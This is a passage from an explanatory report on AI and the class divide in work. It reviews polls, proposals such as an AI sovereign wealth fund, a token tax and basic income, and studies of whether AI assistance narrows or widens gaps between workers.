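Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 84% supported free training or education for workers displaced by AI. Seventy-nine percent supported rules that would force companies to share productivity gains from AI through higher pay, better benefits and shorter hours. The least popular proposal, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI to finance a fund for the unemployed, had 69% support. Ravi Mangla, a spokesperson for the group, called the issue "a political layup" that candidates were failing to take.

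### A public stake in AI companies

If owners are going to collect most of the gains from AI, one response is to give the public a stake in AI companies. Semafor reported that Jacquez called Vermont Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to do this "part of a solution". Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it generates should benefit humanity.

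Sanders released the text of the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on large AI companies. The threshold is $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business so that the tax applied only to the AI part. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, would hold the shares and could never sell them. The bill also forbids using the fund to bail out the companies.

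The shares would carry votes, which a seven-member commission could use to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders gave widespread job losses as an example of such harm. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. The plan goes further than the "public wealth fund" that OpenAI proposed in the spring, which was about giving every citizen a financial stake.

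*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 for each American. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the fund couldn't sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share, so to give the public $350 billion a year, they would have to pay their other shareholders $350 billion too.

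In the clerk example, dividing half of the machine owners' $2.2 million equally among the 150 workers would give each about $7,300. A clerk would then have $40,300, slightly more than before AI took over the task. So a public stake could in principle undo the damage, if it covered all the owners who gained.

Sanders' bill covers only companies that sell AI. An insurer that replaces half its claims staff with AI pays its supplier a fee and keeps the rest of the savings, and the public would own no part of the insurer. The question about who benefits from AI covered business owners and executives in general, most of whom run companies that, like the insurer, don't sell AI. Rules for sharing productivity gains, like those in the Working Families Power poll, would affect these employers directly, as would stronger unions. The Economic Policy Institute helped lead a group of 40 organizations that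 pressed Congress for protections at work (*More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The group's letter warned that employers' use of AI could endanger workers' rights and expose workers to discrimination.

Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, as Fortune (2026) reported, and it has little chance in a Republican Congress. But President Trump has also suggested that the government take stakes in AI companies, without saying how large the stakes would be or what the government would do with them.

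### Taxes on AI, and jobs paid for with them

Groundwork's sister organization, Groundwork Action, supports the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced on August 7, 2026. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Jacquez warned that workers could end up with nothing while the big technology companies profit from AI.

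The bill would tax large AI companies on either the tokens they sell or their AI revenue, whichever brings in more. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process and suppliers use to measure usage. The rates would start at 2% of the value of the tokens or 3% of revenue and rise once unemployment passed 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A company that runs a freely downloadable model itself to cut its workforce costs would be the one to pay the tax. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, unions and others to create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

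Casar expects the tax to slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs. The reasoning is that employers pay tax on wages but get tax breaks for machines, which encourages them to automate. At the starting rates, the effect would be slight. If a company replaced a $40,000 clerk with AI services costing $10,000 a year, a 3% tax would add $300 if the supplier passed on all of it. The tax would have to be many times higher to change the company's decision. At first, it would mainly raise money and establish a system that could raise more.

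The trigger is also crude, because unemployment rises in ordinary recessions and the tax would rise with it whether or not AI was to blame. But nobody would have to prove which layoffs AI had caused, which could be very hard.

Other proposals differ mainly in what they would tax. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to base part of the tax on the energy that data centers use. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, while admitting that it was against his own economic interest.

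Jacquez leans toward a jobs program rather than a cash payment. The New Republic describes Jacquez as favoring a federal job guarantee, which would offer public work to anyone who can't find a job, because Jacquez thinks most people want to earn their income. The Working Families Party's platform also offers union jobs instead of a dividend, though Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) notes that the platform doesn't explain how the program would work.

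### Universal basic income

Jacquez dismissed universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of whether they work. Casar criticized it more harshly in Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026), calling it Silicon Valley's way of making 10% or 20% unemployment "more tolerable" while a few people get extremely rich. Some progressives also doubt that the billionaires who recommend it would pay for it. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said so in Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires’ UBI support* (2026), although Representative Ilhan Omar, who has sponsored a bill for a pilot program, was happy to have the billionaires "on board".

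The case for a basic income is strongest if there won't be enough work. Amodei has argued that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, a large part of the workforce will need long-term income support, not just incentives to hire or retrain. In an interview with Polychroniou (2026), *Backing for UBI Is Growing*, the economist Nancy Folbre argued that basic support should be a human right and that regular payments would cushion people through long periods of high unemployment. Folbre wants the payment to come on top of existing social programs, which addresses the common fear on the left that it would replace them. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, adds that companies need customers, and people without wages can't buy much.

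A job guarantee has weaknesses that a basic income doesn't. It does nothing for people who are too ill to work or who look after relatives full time. And if machines could do most work better and more cheaply, the government would increasingly have to invent jobs to keep people occupied. Jacquez's point about wanting to earn a living is a good reason to keep people in useful work, but a much weaker reason to create jobs that exist only to justify the pay.

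The obvious problem with giving every American $1,000 a month is the cost. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute puts it at $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. Bourne also notes that people in American trials worked less, and thinks it is far too early to fund a response to a collapse in employment that has not happened. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, tries to address this with an "AI dividend" that would begin only when economic data showed that AI was displacing workers. Public stakes in AI companies and a tax on tokens would pay for it. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes a memo that describes the dividend as "an insurance policy".

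Jacquez and supporters of a basic income disagree less than it seems. Sanders' fund would send everyone a check with no work requirement, which is a very small basic income, about a twelfth of the amount in Bourne's estimate. Jacquez must therefore be rejecting cash only as the main answer to lost jobs.

### Which remedies attract support

The Groundwork survey has no questions about policy, either among those published or among the 23 that Ipsos is holding back. A worker who thinks owners will get most of the benefit from AI might want a public stake, a stronger union or no government action at all, so Groundwork has to rely on other polls to make the case for its remedies.

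The largest is by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), a group that develops policies for spreading the gains from AI. For *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), CSAIP tested 79 economic policies with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents read a very short argument for a policy and one against it, then had to choose between support and opposition. Net support is the share in favor minus the share against.

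Of the 79 policies, 61 had more supporters than opponents, 48 led by at least 15 points, and the top dozen led by more than 40. Policies on jobs and training were clearly more popular than those on taxes, income support, and public or worker ownership. Retraining and compensation for workers who lose out to automation were especially popular. This ranking is consistent with Jacquez's preference for jobs over cash, which other survey evidence also supports. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti found that Americans prefer a jobs guarantee to a basic income as a response to job loss.

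The ranking is less favorable to the public stake. A Verasight (2026) poll of 1,690 adults, taken on the day Sanders released the bill and the day after, found that 69% favored making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% when the question named Sanders. But Verasight's announcement doesn't mention any opposing argument in the question, while CSAIP's respondents always saw one. CSAIP also describes ownership schemes and new taxes as the least familiar ideas it tested, so opinions on them may shift once opponents start to campaign.

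CSAIP's totals also suggest that familiar policies with no reference to AI were safer to campaign on than AI policies. Majorities supported 30 of the 31 policies that did not mention AI, compared with 31 of the 48 that did. The two sets contain different policies, so mentioning AI may not have reduced support for any of them.

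## The view that the gap comes from unequal access to AI

Groundwork expects owners to take most of the gains from AI. Some organizations that work with low-wage workers are more hopeful about the technology itself. They think AI helps most people who use it, and that lower-paid workers mainly lack the chance to use it.

Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that works on education and employment, takes this view. Molly Blankenship, an associate vice president there, told Fox Business that some workers, but not all, are already benefiting from AI, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Blankenship wants more people to have access to AI for their daily tasks. Merit America, a nonprofit that trains low-wage workers for better-paid careers, emphasizes courses more. Its co-chief executive, Rebecca Taber Staehelin, called for "a reskilling infrastructure that moves as fast as technology disruption"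 in Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs*.

If this view is right, the gap on the own-job question could shrink without any change in who owns the technology. Surveys show clearly that people in better jobs use AI more, but it is much harder to show that lower-paid workers would benefit as much from it, because they tend to do different work.

### The American Job Quality Study

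The best figures for this view come from the American Job Quality Study, which JFF runs with Gallup, the Families & Workers Fund and the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research. *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs* (Peck, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed 17,874 employed adults aged 18 to 75 between January 26 and March 24, 2026. More than 11,000 people took part in both 2025 and 2026 (Gallup, *The American Job Quality Study*, 2026). The sample is nationally representative and includes part-timers and people who aren't on an employer's regular payroll, whom many surveys leave out.

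The researchers judge a job on five dimensions:

- financial well-being, meaning fair pay, stable employment and benefits
- a safe and respectful workplace
- opportunities to learn and advance
- influence over decisions about the job, including the introduction of new technology
- a predictable schedule, a manageable workload and some control over how and when the work gets done.

The Upjohn Institute's *Landmark study shows less than half of U.S. workers have a quality job* (2025) defines a "quality job" as one that meets minimum standards on at least three of the five. A badly paid job can therefore qualify if it does well enough in other respects. In both 2025 and 2026, 41% of workers had a quality job.

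*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees in the 2026 survey used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. The other 18% used it occasionally. Weekly use was 40% among college graduates and 17% among everyone else. It was 37% among managers and 25% among employees who don't supervise anyone.

Regular users were also much more positive about what AI did for them, as the figures in Infobae show.

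| What users said AI did for them | Regular users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Helped them finish tasks faster | 79% | 37% |
| Led to more creative solutions | 67% | 39% |
| Let them focus on the more interesting parts of the job | 61% | 27% |
| Improved the quality of their work | 59% | 26% |

These are users' own impressions. They would probably differ in this way even if using AI more often didn't make it more helpful, because people who get little out of AI have less reason to use it every week.

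The study also found that 52% of weekly AI users had a quality job, compared with 32% of people who never used AI. The survey can't show that AI improved anyone's job, and the researchers don't claim it did. The summary of Gallup's own article on the results, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), describes AI users as more likely to "already" hold quality jobs, which suggests that the good job usually came first.

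The figures for occasional users support the same conclusion. About half of them must have a quality job for the share among all workers to be 41%, though rounding could move this estimate by around five points. So occasional users seem to have quality jobs about as often as weekly users do, although they report much smaller benefits from AI. If AI were making jobs better, weekly users should have quality jobs clearly more often. The pattern makes more sense if quality jobs give people the chance to try AI, and their tasks then determine how much they use it.

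### The Merit America poll

Merit America commissioned the polling company HarrisX to survey people who earn under $50,000 a year, have a bachelor's degree or less, and are working or looking for work. HarrisX's *Findings from a Nationwide Survey of Low-Wage Workers* (2025) reports 3,048 online interviews between October 28 and November 11, 2025. About 2,000 were extra interviews in five states and five metropolitan areas, which HarrisX weighted down to match those places' real share of the population. The national results are therefore about as precise as a poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Unlike Ipsos and Gallup, HarrisX doesn't describe its online panel as randomly recruited.

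These workers were split on AI, with 48% feeling positive and 52% negative. In all, 49% thought they were likely to lose their job to AI at some point, including 17% who thought it very likely. Only 10% of lower-paid workers told Ipsos that AI would replace their job, but the questions differed, as HarrisX set no time limit and asked only how likely the loss was.

The case for training relies on two other results. Eighty-six percent said they would probably take part in training if it were free, and 76% said that access to ongoing training would make them more confident about working in "the AI economy". The question wording in Merit America's *Nationwide Survey of Low Wage Workers* (2025) makes both results less impressive. The 86% were asked about "training and coursework" in general, which could include courses unrelated to AI, such as welding. When HarrisX asked what type of training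 would help their careers most, 46% chose on-the-job training and 39% chose skills specific to their job. Digital or AI literacy came ninth out of ten, with 18%. The question about confidence offered no neutral answer, so the 24% who said training would make them less confident probably include many who expected it to make no difference.

Telling a pollster that you would take a free course also doesn't commit you to taking one. Half of the respondents said the cost of programs held them back, and a free course would solve that. But 60% had at some point passed up training because of housing costs, and 57% because of grocery costs. Someone working two jobs to cover the rent may need paid time off to study more than a discount on tuition.

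JFF's own survey of more than 3,000 Americans, reported in *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), found less interest in AI skills in particular. In November 2025, 37% wanted to become more familiar with AI tools, down from 48% a year earlier, and 52% of workers saw no need to learn new skills because of AI. The survey also found that 31% of people without a four-year degree had received AI training at work, compared with 37% of all workers. That gap is too small to explain why more than twice as many graduates as non-graduates use AI every week.

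Employers' encouragement varies more with education. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 31% of workers with a graduate degree agreed that their employer encouraged them to use AI, compared with 8% of those with a high school degree or less. Managers may be overlooking less educated staff, or fewer of those staff may have work that AI can do.

### Whether using AI makes people hopeful

In the Groundwork survey, about half of higher-paid workers and at most about a quarter of lower-paid workers used AI at least monthly. For this difference in use to explain the whole 21-point gap in hope, roughly four in five users and almost no non-users would have to expect AI to improve their job, which seems too extreme. If instead 60% of users and 17% of non-users expected an improvement, which would give about the right average for all workers, the difference in use would account for around 11 points, or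 half the gap. The 60% and 17% figures are guesses, but Ipsos could replace them with real ones by publishing the answers to the own-job question separately for users and non-users.

Even those 11 points would not show that using AI made people hopeful. The Federal Reserve also found that users were more positive than non-users about AI's effect on their careers. It suggested that people may learn from experience that AI is useful, or may use it because it suits their jobs. If the second explanation is right, giving a hotel cleaner an AI account would change very little.

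Some of the Fed's results favor the idea that people are missing out. Forty-four percent of all workers thought AI would save time in their job, but only 25% had used it in the previous month. Since 81% of users agreed that it saves time, just under a third of *non*-users must have agreed too. They would be the obvious people to offer better access first. Other results support the view that the gap comes from the jobs themselves. Among employees who usually decide for themselves how to do their tasks, 30% used AI, compared with 20% of those with less control, and a new subscription wouldn't give workers more control.

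Following the same people as they start or stop using AI is a better way to separate the two explanations. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a working paper from the research network CESifo, does this with Gallup's panel of employees. Makridis, an economist who works with Gallup, used answers from 33,743 workers between 2023 and early 2026, most of whom took part more than once.

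The difference in use between income groups grew quickly over that period. In 2023, roughly 8% to 11% of workers in most household income groups used AI at least a few times a week. By early 2026, the shares were:

| Household income | Uses AI at least a few times a week |
|---|---|
| Under $48,000 | 19% |
| $48,000 to $89,900 | 20% |
| $90,000 to $119,900 | 26% |
| $120,000 to $179,900 | 33% |
| $180,000 or more | 46% |

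The poorest group is barely behind the next income group. Nearly all of the difference is among households above $90,000, so if unequal access is the cause, it affects middle-income workers almost as much as the lowest-paid.

When Makridis compared different people, frequent users of AI rated their productivity gains from it 1.11 standard deviations higher than people who seldom or never used it, a very large difference. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread.) Makridis then compared each person's answers at different times, which removes the influence of lasting characteristics such as ambition or schooling. The difference fell to 0.18 standard deviations, or 0.39 after also allowing for trends in each occupation.

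Most of the original difference therefore seems to have come from the kind of people who use AI a lot, and much less from the use itself. But the within-person figures may be somewhat too low. They rely on workers moving between frequent, occasional and no use, which only about 27% ever did, and mistakes in people's answers tend to hide real effects in this kind of analysis.

The remaining difference may not be an effect of AI either. Someone promoted to a desk job may start using AI and feel more productive in the same month, and the promotion could explain both. Makridis tried to address this by looking separately at people who changed employers, since a move puts the same person in a new workplace. In this group, frequent AI use was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more burnout where the employer had no clear plan for AI. Almost all of that extra burnout disappeared where there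 was a clear plan, and job satisfaction followed a similar pattern. But people choose their new employers, and a company that explains its AI plans well may be better run in other ways. Makridis acknowledges that the study can't prove cause and effect as a randomized experiment could, though it can rule out lasting differences between people as the whole explanation.

Makridis measured perceived productivity, engagement, burnout and satisfaction, none of which is quite the same as hope, and didn't ask whether workers thought AI would improve their jobs. The paper's measure of fear complicates the argument for access. Workers who thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 points more likely to use AI frequently. Wider use could therefore bring lower-paid workers both more hope and more fear. The own-job question allows only one answer, so it would record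 only one of these.

People who said their organization had a clear AI plan were 27 points more likely to use AI frequently, even after Makridis allowed for differences in age, education and other characteristics. When people trusted their leaders more than usual, frequent use was also associated with much larger perceived gains. These findings support a broader version of the access argument, in which workers need a say in how AI is used as well as access to it. Ben Pring of JFF makes this argument in *Worker anxiety over AI is growing and employers aren't preparing employees*, warning that gaps could widen if workers lack either one. In JFF's survey, 56% of workers had never been consulted about how their employer uses AI.

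### Why people with access don't use AI

Differences in AI use persist in workplaces that provide AI tools, though they should mostly disappear there if access were the main obstacle. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* draws on a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees. Among those whose employers made AI available, 67% of leaders used it at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees responsible only for their own work, a gap of 21 points. Among all workers at the end of 2025, including those without tools, Makridis found a gap of about 20 points between the same two groups, with shares in the low 40s and low 20s.

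AI use among ordinary employees was still about twice as high where tools were available, so access probably matters. But some of that difference must be because employers buy AI for staff who have a use for it.

Gallup also asked people who had AI available and never used it for their reasons, and they could give more than one.

| Reason for not using available AI tools | Share of non-users |
|---|---|
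| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% |
| Ethical opposition to AI | 43% |
| Concerns about privacy, security or compliance | 43% |
| Don't believe AI can assist with their work | 39% |
| Have tried it at work and didn't find it helpful | About 25% |
| Don't feel prepared to use it effectively | About 20% |

The last two figures come from *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story on the same survey. Lack of preparation, the problem that training addresses most directly, is the least common of the six. A good course might also persuade some of the 39% who see no use for AI in their work, though some of them are probably right. It won't do much to persuade people who object to AI on principle.

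Workers who use AI may still prefer to do some tasks themselves. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, told the Associated Press that she uses AI weekly for mundane tasks but still makes her own PowerPoint slides, because it took her time to get good at it.

These non-users all work for employers that provide AI, and Gallup's figures combine workers at every pay level. Lower-paid workers may have different reasons for not using it. Many work for employers that have no AI tools. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that even in August 2026, only 49% of employees said their organization had adopted AI.

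### What training has achieved

No published randomized trial appears to show that AI training raises the pay or confidence of low-paid workers. Such a trial would offer training to a random selection of the workers who wanted it, then compare their earnings with those of the rest a year or two later. Without random selection, it is hard to know whether the training helped or attracted people who would have done well anyway.

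The closest evidence is about use and comes from training pilots in the United Kingdom. Google, which ran the pilots and sells AI products, found that a few hours of instruction doubled daily use of AI, and that use was still high months later. Participants estimated that AI saved them more than 122 hours a year, a little over two hours a week. Neowin's *Google says AI can help boost productivity by 122 hours per year* reports that they came from a union, small businesses and a dozen schools, so at least some were probably not highly paid. The rise in use suggests that some people stay away from AI mainly because nobody has shown them how it works.

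Merit America reports that its learners are more optimistic about AI and more confident in their ability to retrain than low-wage workers in general (*Merit America's 2025 Impact Report*). People who sign up for a career program are likely to be more confident than average before they start. Merit America also credits its programs with more than $1 billion in cumulative wage gains for over 18,000 learners, but this is its own estimate, and it covers training for various careers, not courses in using AI.

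Two registered trials are closer to what is needed. *Generative AI, Digital Skills, and Mental Wellbeing* plans to randomize 45 training classes with about 500 people, though the registry lists the training as incomplete. *Making Workers AI Ready* tests whether workers start using AI after seeing evidence that it raises productivity. Neither trial appears to be mainly about pay.

The evidence is stronger that less educated people can benefit once they have the tools. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave randomly chosen adults an AI assistant for a business task, and those with less education improved most. Low-wage workers who already use AI also report large gains, according to AEI's *Who benefits from AI?*, which describes a survey of 81,000 users of Anthropic's Claude. But those users chose to use Claude, so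 low-wage workers who find it useless would be unlikely to appear in the survey. Workers who do a task better with AI also may not get a raise.

Oduro and Akanegbu (2026) warn in *(404) Job Not Found* that disadvantaged workers who enroll in online courses and bootcamps to get into AI often end up in short-term, low-wage work. Others can't attend because of everything else they have to do to get by.

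Ordinary job training has a better record. Between 2012 and 2023, people from occupations where AI could do or speed up many tasks earned about $1,470 more per quarter after federally funded training than similar people who received only job-search help. Those who trained for AI-intensive work gained less, about $1,040 per quarter, and most of the gains came in recent years when employers were short of staff. Low-wage workers who ranked on-the-job training and job-specific skills far above AI literacy may have judged their prospects quite well.

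## The view that AI narrows differences between workers

Better access and training might help lower-paid workers benefit as much from AI as better-paid workers do. A more optimistic view is that they could benefit more, because AI can pass on some of what experts know, and this helps most those who didn't already know it. Gaps in performance, and perhaps in pay, would then shrink.

### Autor's case for rebuilding middle-class jobs

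David Autor, the MIT economist who co-wrote *Building pro-worker AI*, made this case in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). He argues that expertise, meaning the knowledge or skill a task requires, pays well only when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both stop people from colliding, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Hardly any crossing guards could do a controller's job, though most controllers could fill in as crossing guards.

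In Autor's account, industrial economies created many jobs for typists, bookkeepers, machinists and others who followed complicated rules well. This "mass expertise" supported a large middle class. Then computers began to follow such rules more cheaply than people could. They also gave doctors, lawyers and managers faster access to information, which made their judgment more valuable. Many people who would once have worked in offices and factories took jobs in cleaning, security and food service instead, and the extra competition for those jobs held down wages.

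Autor thinks AI could reverse this, because it learns from examples and can help with tasks that require judgment as well as those that follow rules. With its help, more people could make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. That would improve jobs for people without degrees, reduce inequality and make services such as health care cheaper.

The main example, nurse practitioners, predates today's AI. They are registered nurses with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only doctors could do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Better electronic records helped, but the role exists mainly because of new training programs and because supporters won changes in the law despite opposition from the doctors' lobby.

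Autor calls the argument "not a forecast" and adds a major condition: AI helps people who already have a foundation of training. Similarly, a video on replacing a fuse box is useful to someone who knows how to handle high-voltage circuits, but could get anyone else electrocuted.

The condition matters a great deal for the class divide. The median nurse practitioner earned $125,900 in 2022, so the example is about well-paid nurses catching up with even better-paid doctors. A cleaner who earns $30,000 and has no medical training to build on would gain much less.

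### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and the MIT researcher Neil Thompson have since worked out when automation raises a job's pay and when it makes the job easier to enter. In *Expertise* (2025), they treat each job as a bundle of tasks, some harder than others, and assume that a worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do.

If machines take a job's simple tasks, people spend their time on the hard ones. The job becomes more expert and better paid, but fewer people qualify for it. If machines take the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment rises, but competition for the work lowers pay.

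Computers took over a lot of routine work in two kinds of clerical job, but that work was the easier part of one job and the harder part of the other.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Basic bookkeeping | Tracking stock and working out prices |
| Work that people kept | Solving problems in the accounts | Counting and stocking |
| Average hourly pay after inflation, 1980 and 2018 | $13.07, then $18.17 | $14.30, then $12.43 |
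| Number of US workers, 1980 and 2018 | 1.62 million, then 1.11 million | 0.54 million, then 1.48 million |

Inventory clerks were the better-paid group in 1980. By 2018 they earned about a third less than accounting clerks.

Expertise may not be the whole explanation. Online shopping created huge demand for stock handlers, and Autor and Thompson accept that employers may have needed fewer accounting clerks once each one got more done. But they found the same pattern across 303 occupations, measuring each job's expertise by the number of rare, specialized words in its task descriptions. When a job's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, according to their plainer account, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). The data end in 2018, so they cover computerization but not generative AI.

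The same task can be simple in one job and require expertise in another, so the same AI tool can raise pay in one and lower it in the other. AI that writes routine code gives senior software engineers more time for design, but routine coding is the skill that got junior engineers hired. Autor and Thompson expect senior pay to rise, entry-level pay to fall, and the field to become easier to enter for people who know what they want to build but can't code well. AI could therefore narrow the gap in coding ability between juniors and seniors while widening the gap in pay.

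In this model, making a job easier to enter usually lowers pay for the people already in it. Whether that narrows the class divide depends on who those workers are and where the newcomers come from. If nurses take over some of doctors' work, the divide narrows. When warehouse software made it easier to become an inventory clerk, pay fell for people who weren't well paid to begin with.

### Experiments in which weaker workers gained most

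The best-known evidence for this view comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them from the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

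The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. On average, agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour. Among the least skilled and least experienced, the gain was about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

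The reason seems to be that the assistant had learned from the best agents. Its developer gave their chats extra weight in training, so beginners received suggestions based on what top performers would have written. Agents retained some of what they learned from these suggestions. During software outages, when the suggestions disappeared, they still did better than they had before they got the assistant.

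The assistant ran on GPT-3, a 2020 model that is primitive by today's standards. In early 2024, Ni, Wang and colleagues tested a later model at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026). They randomly gave about half of 5,940 fairly new support agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Customers rated their chats from one to five. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents who had been rated worst before the experiment, and by 0.19 and 0.08 points for the next two fifths. It made no clear difference for the second-best fifth and lowered ratings by 0.28 points for the best.

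Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines. Agents handled several chats at once, and the top group stayed away from each chat for longer and replied more slowly when using the assistant. Luck may also have exaggerated the results at both ends, since some agents with very low ratings had just had a bad month and would have recovered anyway, and some at the top had just had a good one. Across all agents, the effect was only 0.04 points, and customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem.

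AI note-taking in hospitals and clinics shows a similar pattern. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it saves the most time for doctors who were slow at paperwork and hardly any for those who were quick.

These studies all compared workers with others in the same job. The business-task experiment by Cruces and colleagues is more relevant to class because it compared people with different levels of education. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina had to answer an email from an imaginary boss, using a short report to work out what had gone wrong in the business and how to fix it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

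Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With AI, both groups improved and the gap fell to 0.14, about a quarter of its original size. In the chat logs, more educated people gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organized the work better, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the task without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did a little better than those who hadn't, so they had learned something from it. But they trailed the more educated users by 0.20 standard deviations. People who had put effort into the task as well as relying heavily on AI did much better. AI narrowed the difference in what people could produce with it more than the difference in what they could do alone.

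An AI model graded the answers and might have favored AI-assisted writing, but two economics students gave similar scores when they graded a tenth of the answers by hand.

### Cases in which stronger workers gained more

Cruces and colleagues list several other studies that found the reverse. In Kenya, researchers gave entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. It made no significant difference to average revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well gained and those that had been doing badly lost. In a university debating competition, AI helped the better debaters more. Data on more than 160,000 software developers showed gains mainly among experienced developers and little sign of any among beginners.

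Newer evidence comes from coding agents, which plan and carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting the next line. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. The more people knew about their problem, the more work Claude did per instruction. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an online guide to this research, reports that novices met a strict standard of success in about 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone else. Novices also gave up more often when they ran into trouble.

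Anthropic's study wasn't an experiment. Anthropic also judged users' expertise from the session itself, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so users may look more expert when a session goes well.

The same data also give some support to the view that AI narrows differences between workers. Expertise here meant knowing the problem rather than knowing how to program. People in other occupations succeeded at coding tasks almost as often as software engineers. An accountant who knows how the books should balance can now build a tool to check them. This is close to what Autor and Thompson predict will happen when AI takes over a job's expert task. But the work opens to people with other valuable knowledge, and many of them are already well paid.

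A University of Chicago study of the coding tool Cursor points the same way. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. With older autocomplete tools, less experienced developers accepted more suggestions. But accepting more code doesn't necessarily mean being more productive. Cursor suggests that experienced developers may be better at judging the code, or may give the agent better-defined tasks.

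*Who the Agent Rewards* explains the difference between the two sets of results by whether the tool or the person supplies the judgment. The support assistant already had good answers to common questions, and a beginner only had to pass them on. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to work out which advice suited their business. An experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group produced both outcomes. On tasks that the AI could do well, consultants who had started below average improved by 43% and the rest by 17%. On a task just beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it, because many followed bad advice.

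This explanation fits most of the evidence, but its division of tasks into two kinds isn't permanent. As AI gets better at planning and at checking its own work, people need to supply less of the judgment, and beginners may catch up again or become unnecessary. In chess, teams of humans and computers were briefly better than either alone, until human help no longer improved the computers' play. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way. Evidence on today's agents is thin. As of June 2026, *Who the Agent Rewards* had identified almost no rigorous studies of agents that work on their own for long stretches.

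### Gaps within occupations and gaps between them

The income gap in the Groundwork survey could be real even if AI always helped weaker performers most. Most of these studies compare better and worse workers within one occupation, while the survey's lower-paid and higher-paid workers are mostly in different occupations.

Suppose an economy has four workers, two claims analysts and two warehouse pickers, with one newcomer and one veteran in each job. AI drafts reports for the analysts. It helps the pickers much less, though the new one uses it to find items. Suppose also that pay follows output, though in reality it may not.

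| | Hourly pay before AI | Hourly pay with AI |
|---|---|---|
| New analyst | $40 | $54 |
| Veteran analyst | $60 | $66 |
| New picker | $16 | $18 |
| Veteran picker | $20 | $20 |
| Gap between the analysts | $20 | $12 |
| Gap between the pickers | $4 | $2 |
| Gap between the average analyst and the average picker | $32 | $41 |

In both jobs the newcomer gains more and the gap shrinks. An experiment in either workplace would correctly report that AI is a leveler. But the gap between the two jobs grows by $9, and inequality among the four workers increases. Statisticians often measure inequality by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which splits neatly into two parts:

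total variance = average variance within occupations + variance between occupations' averages

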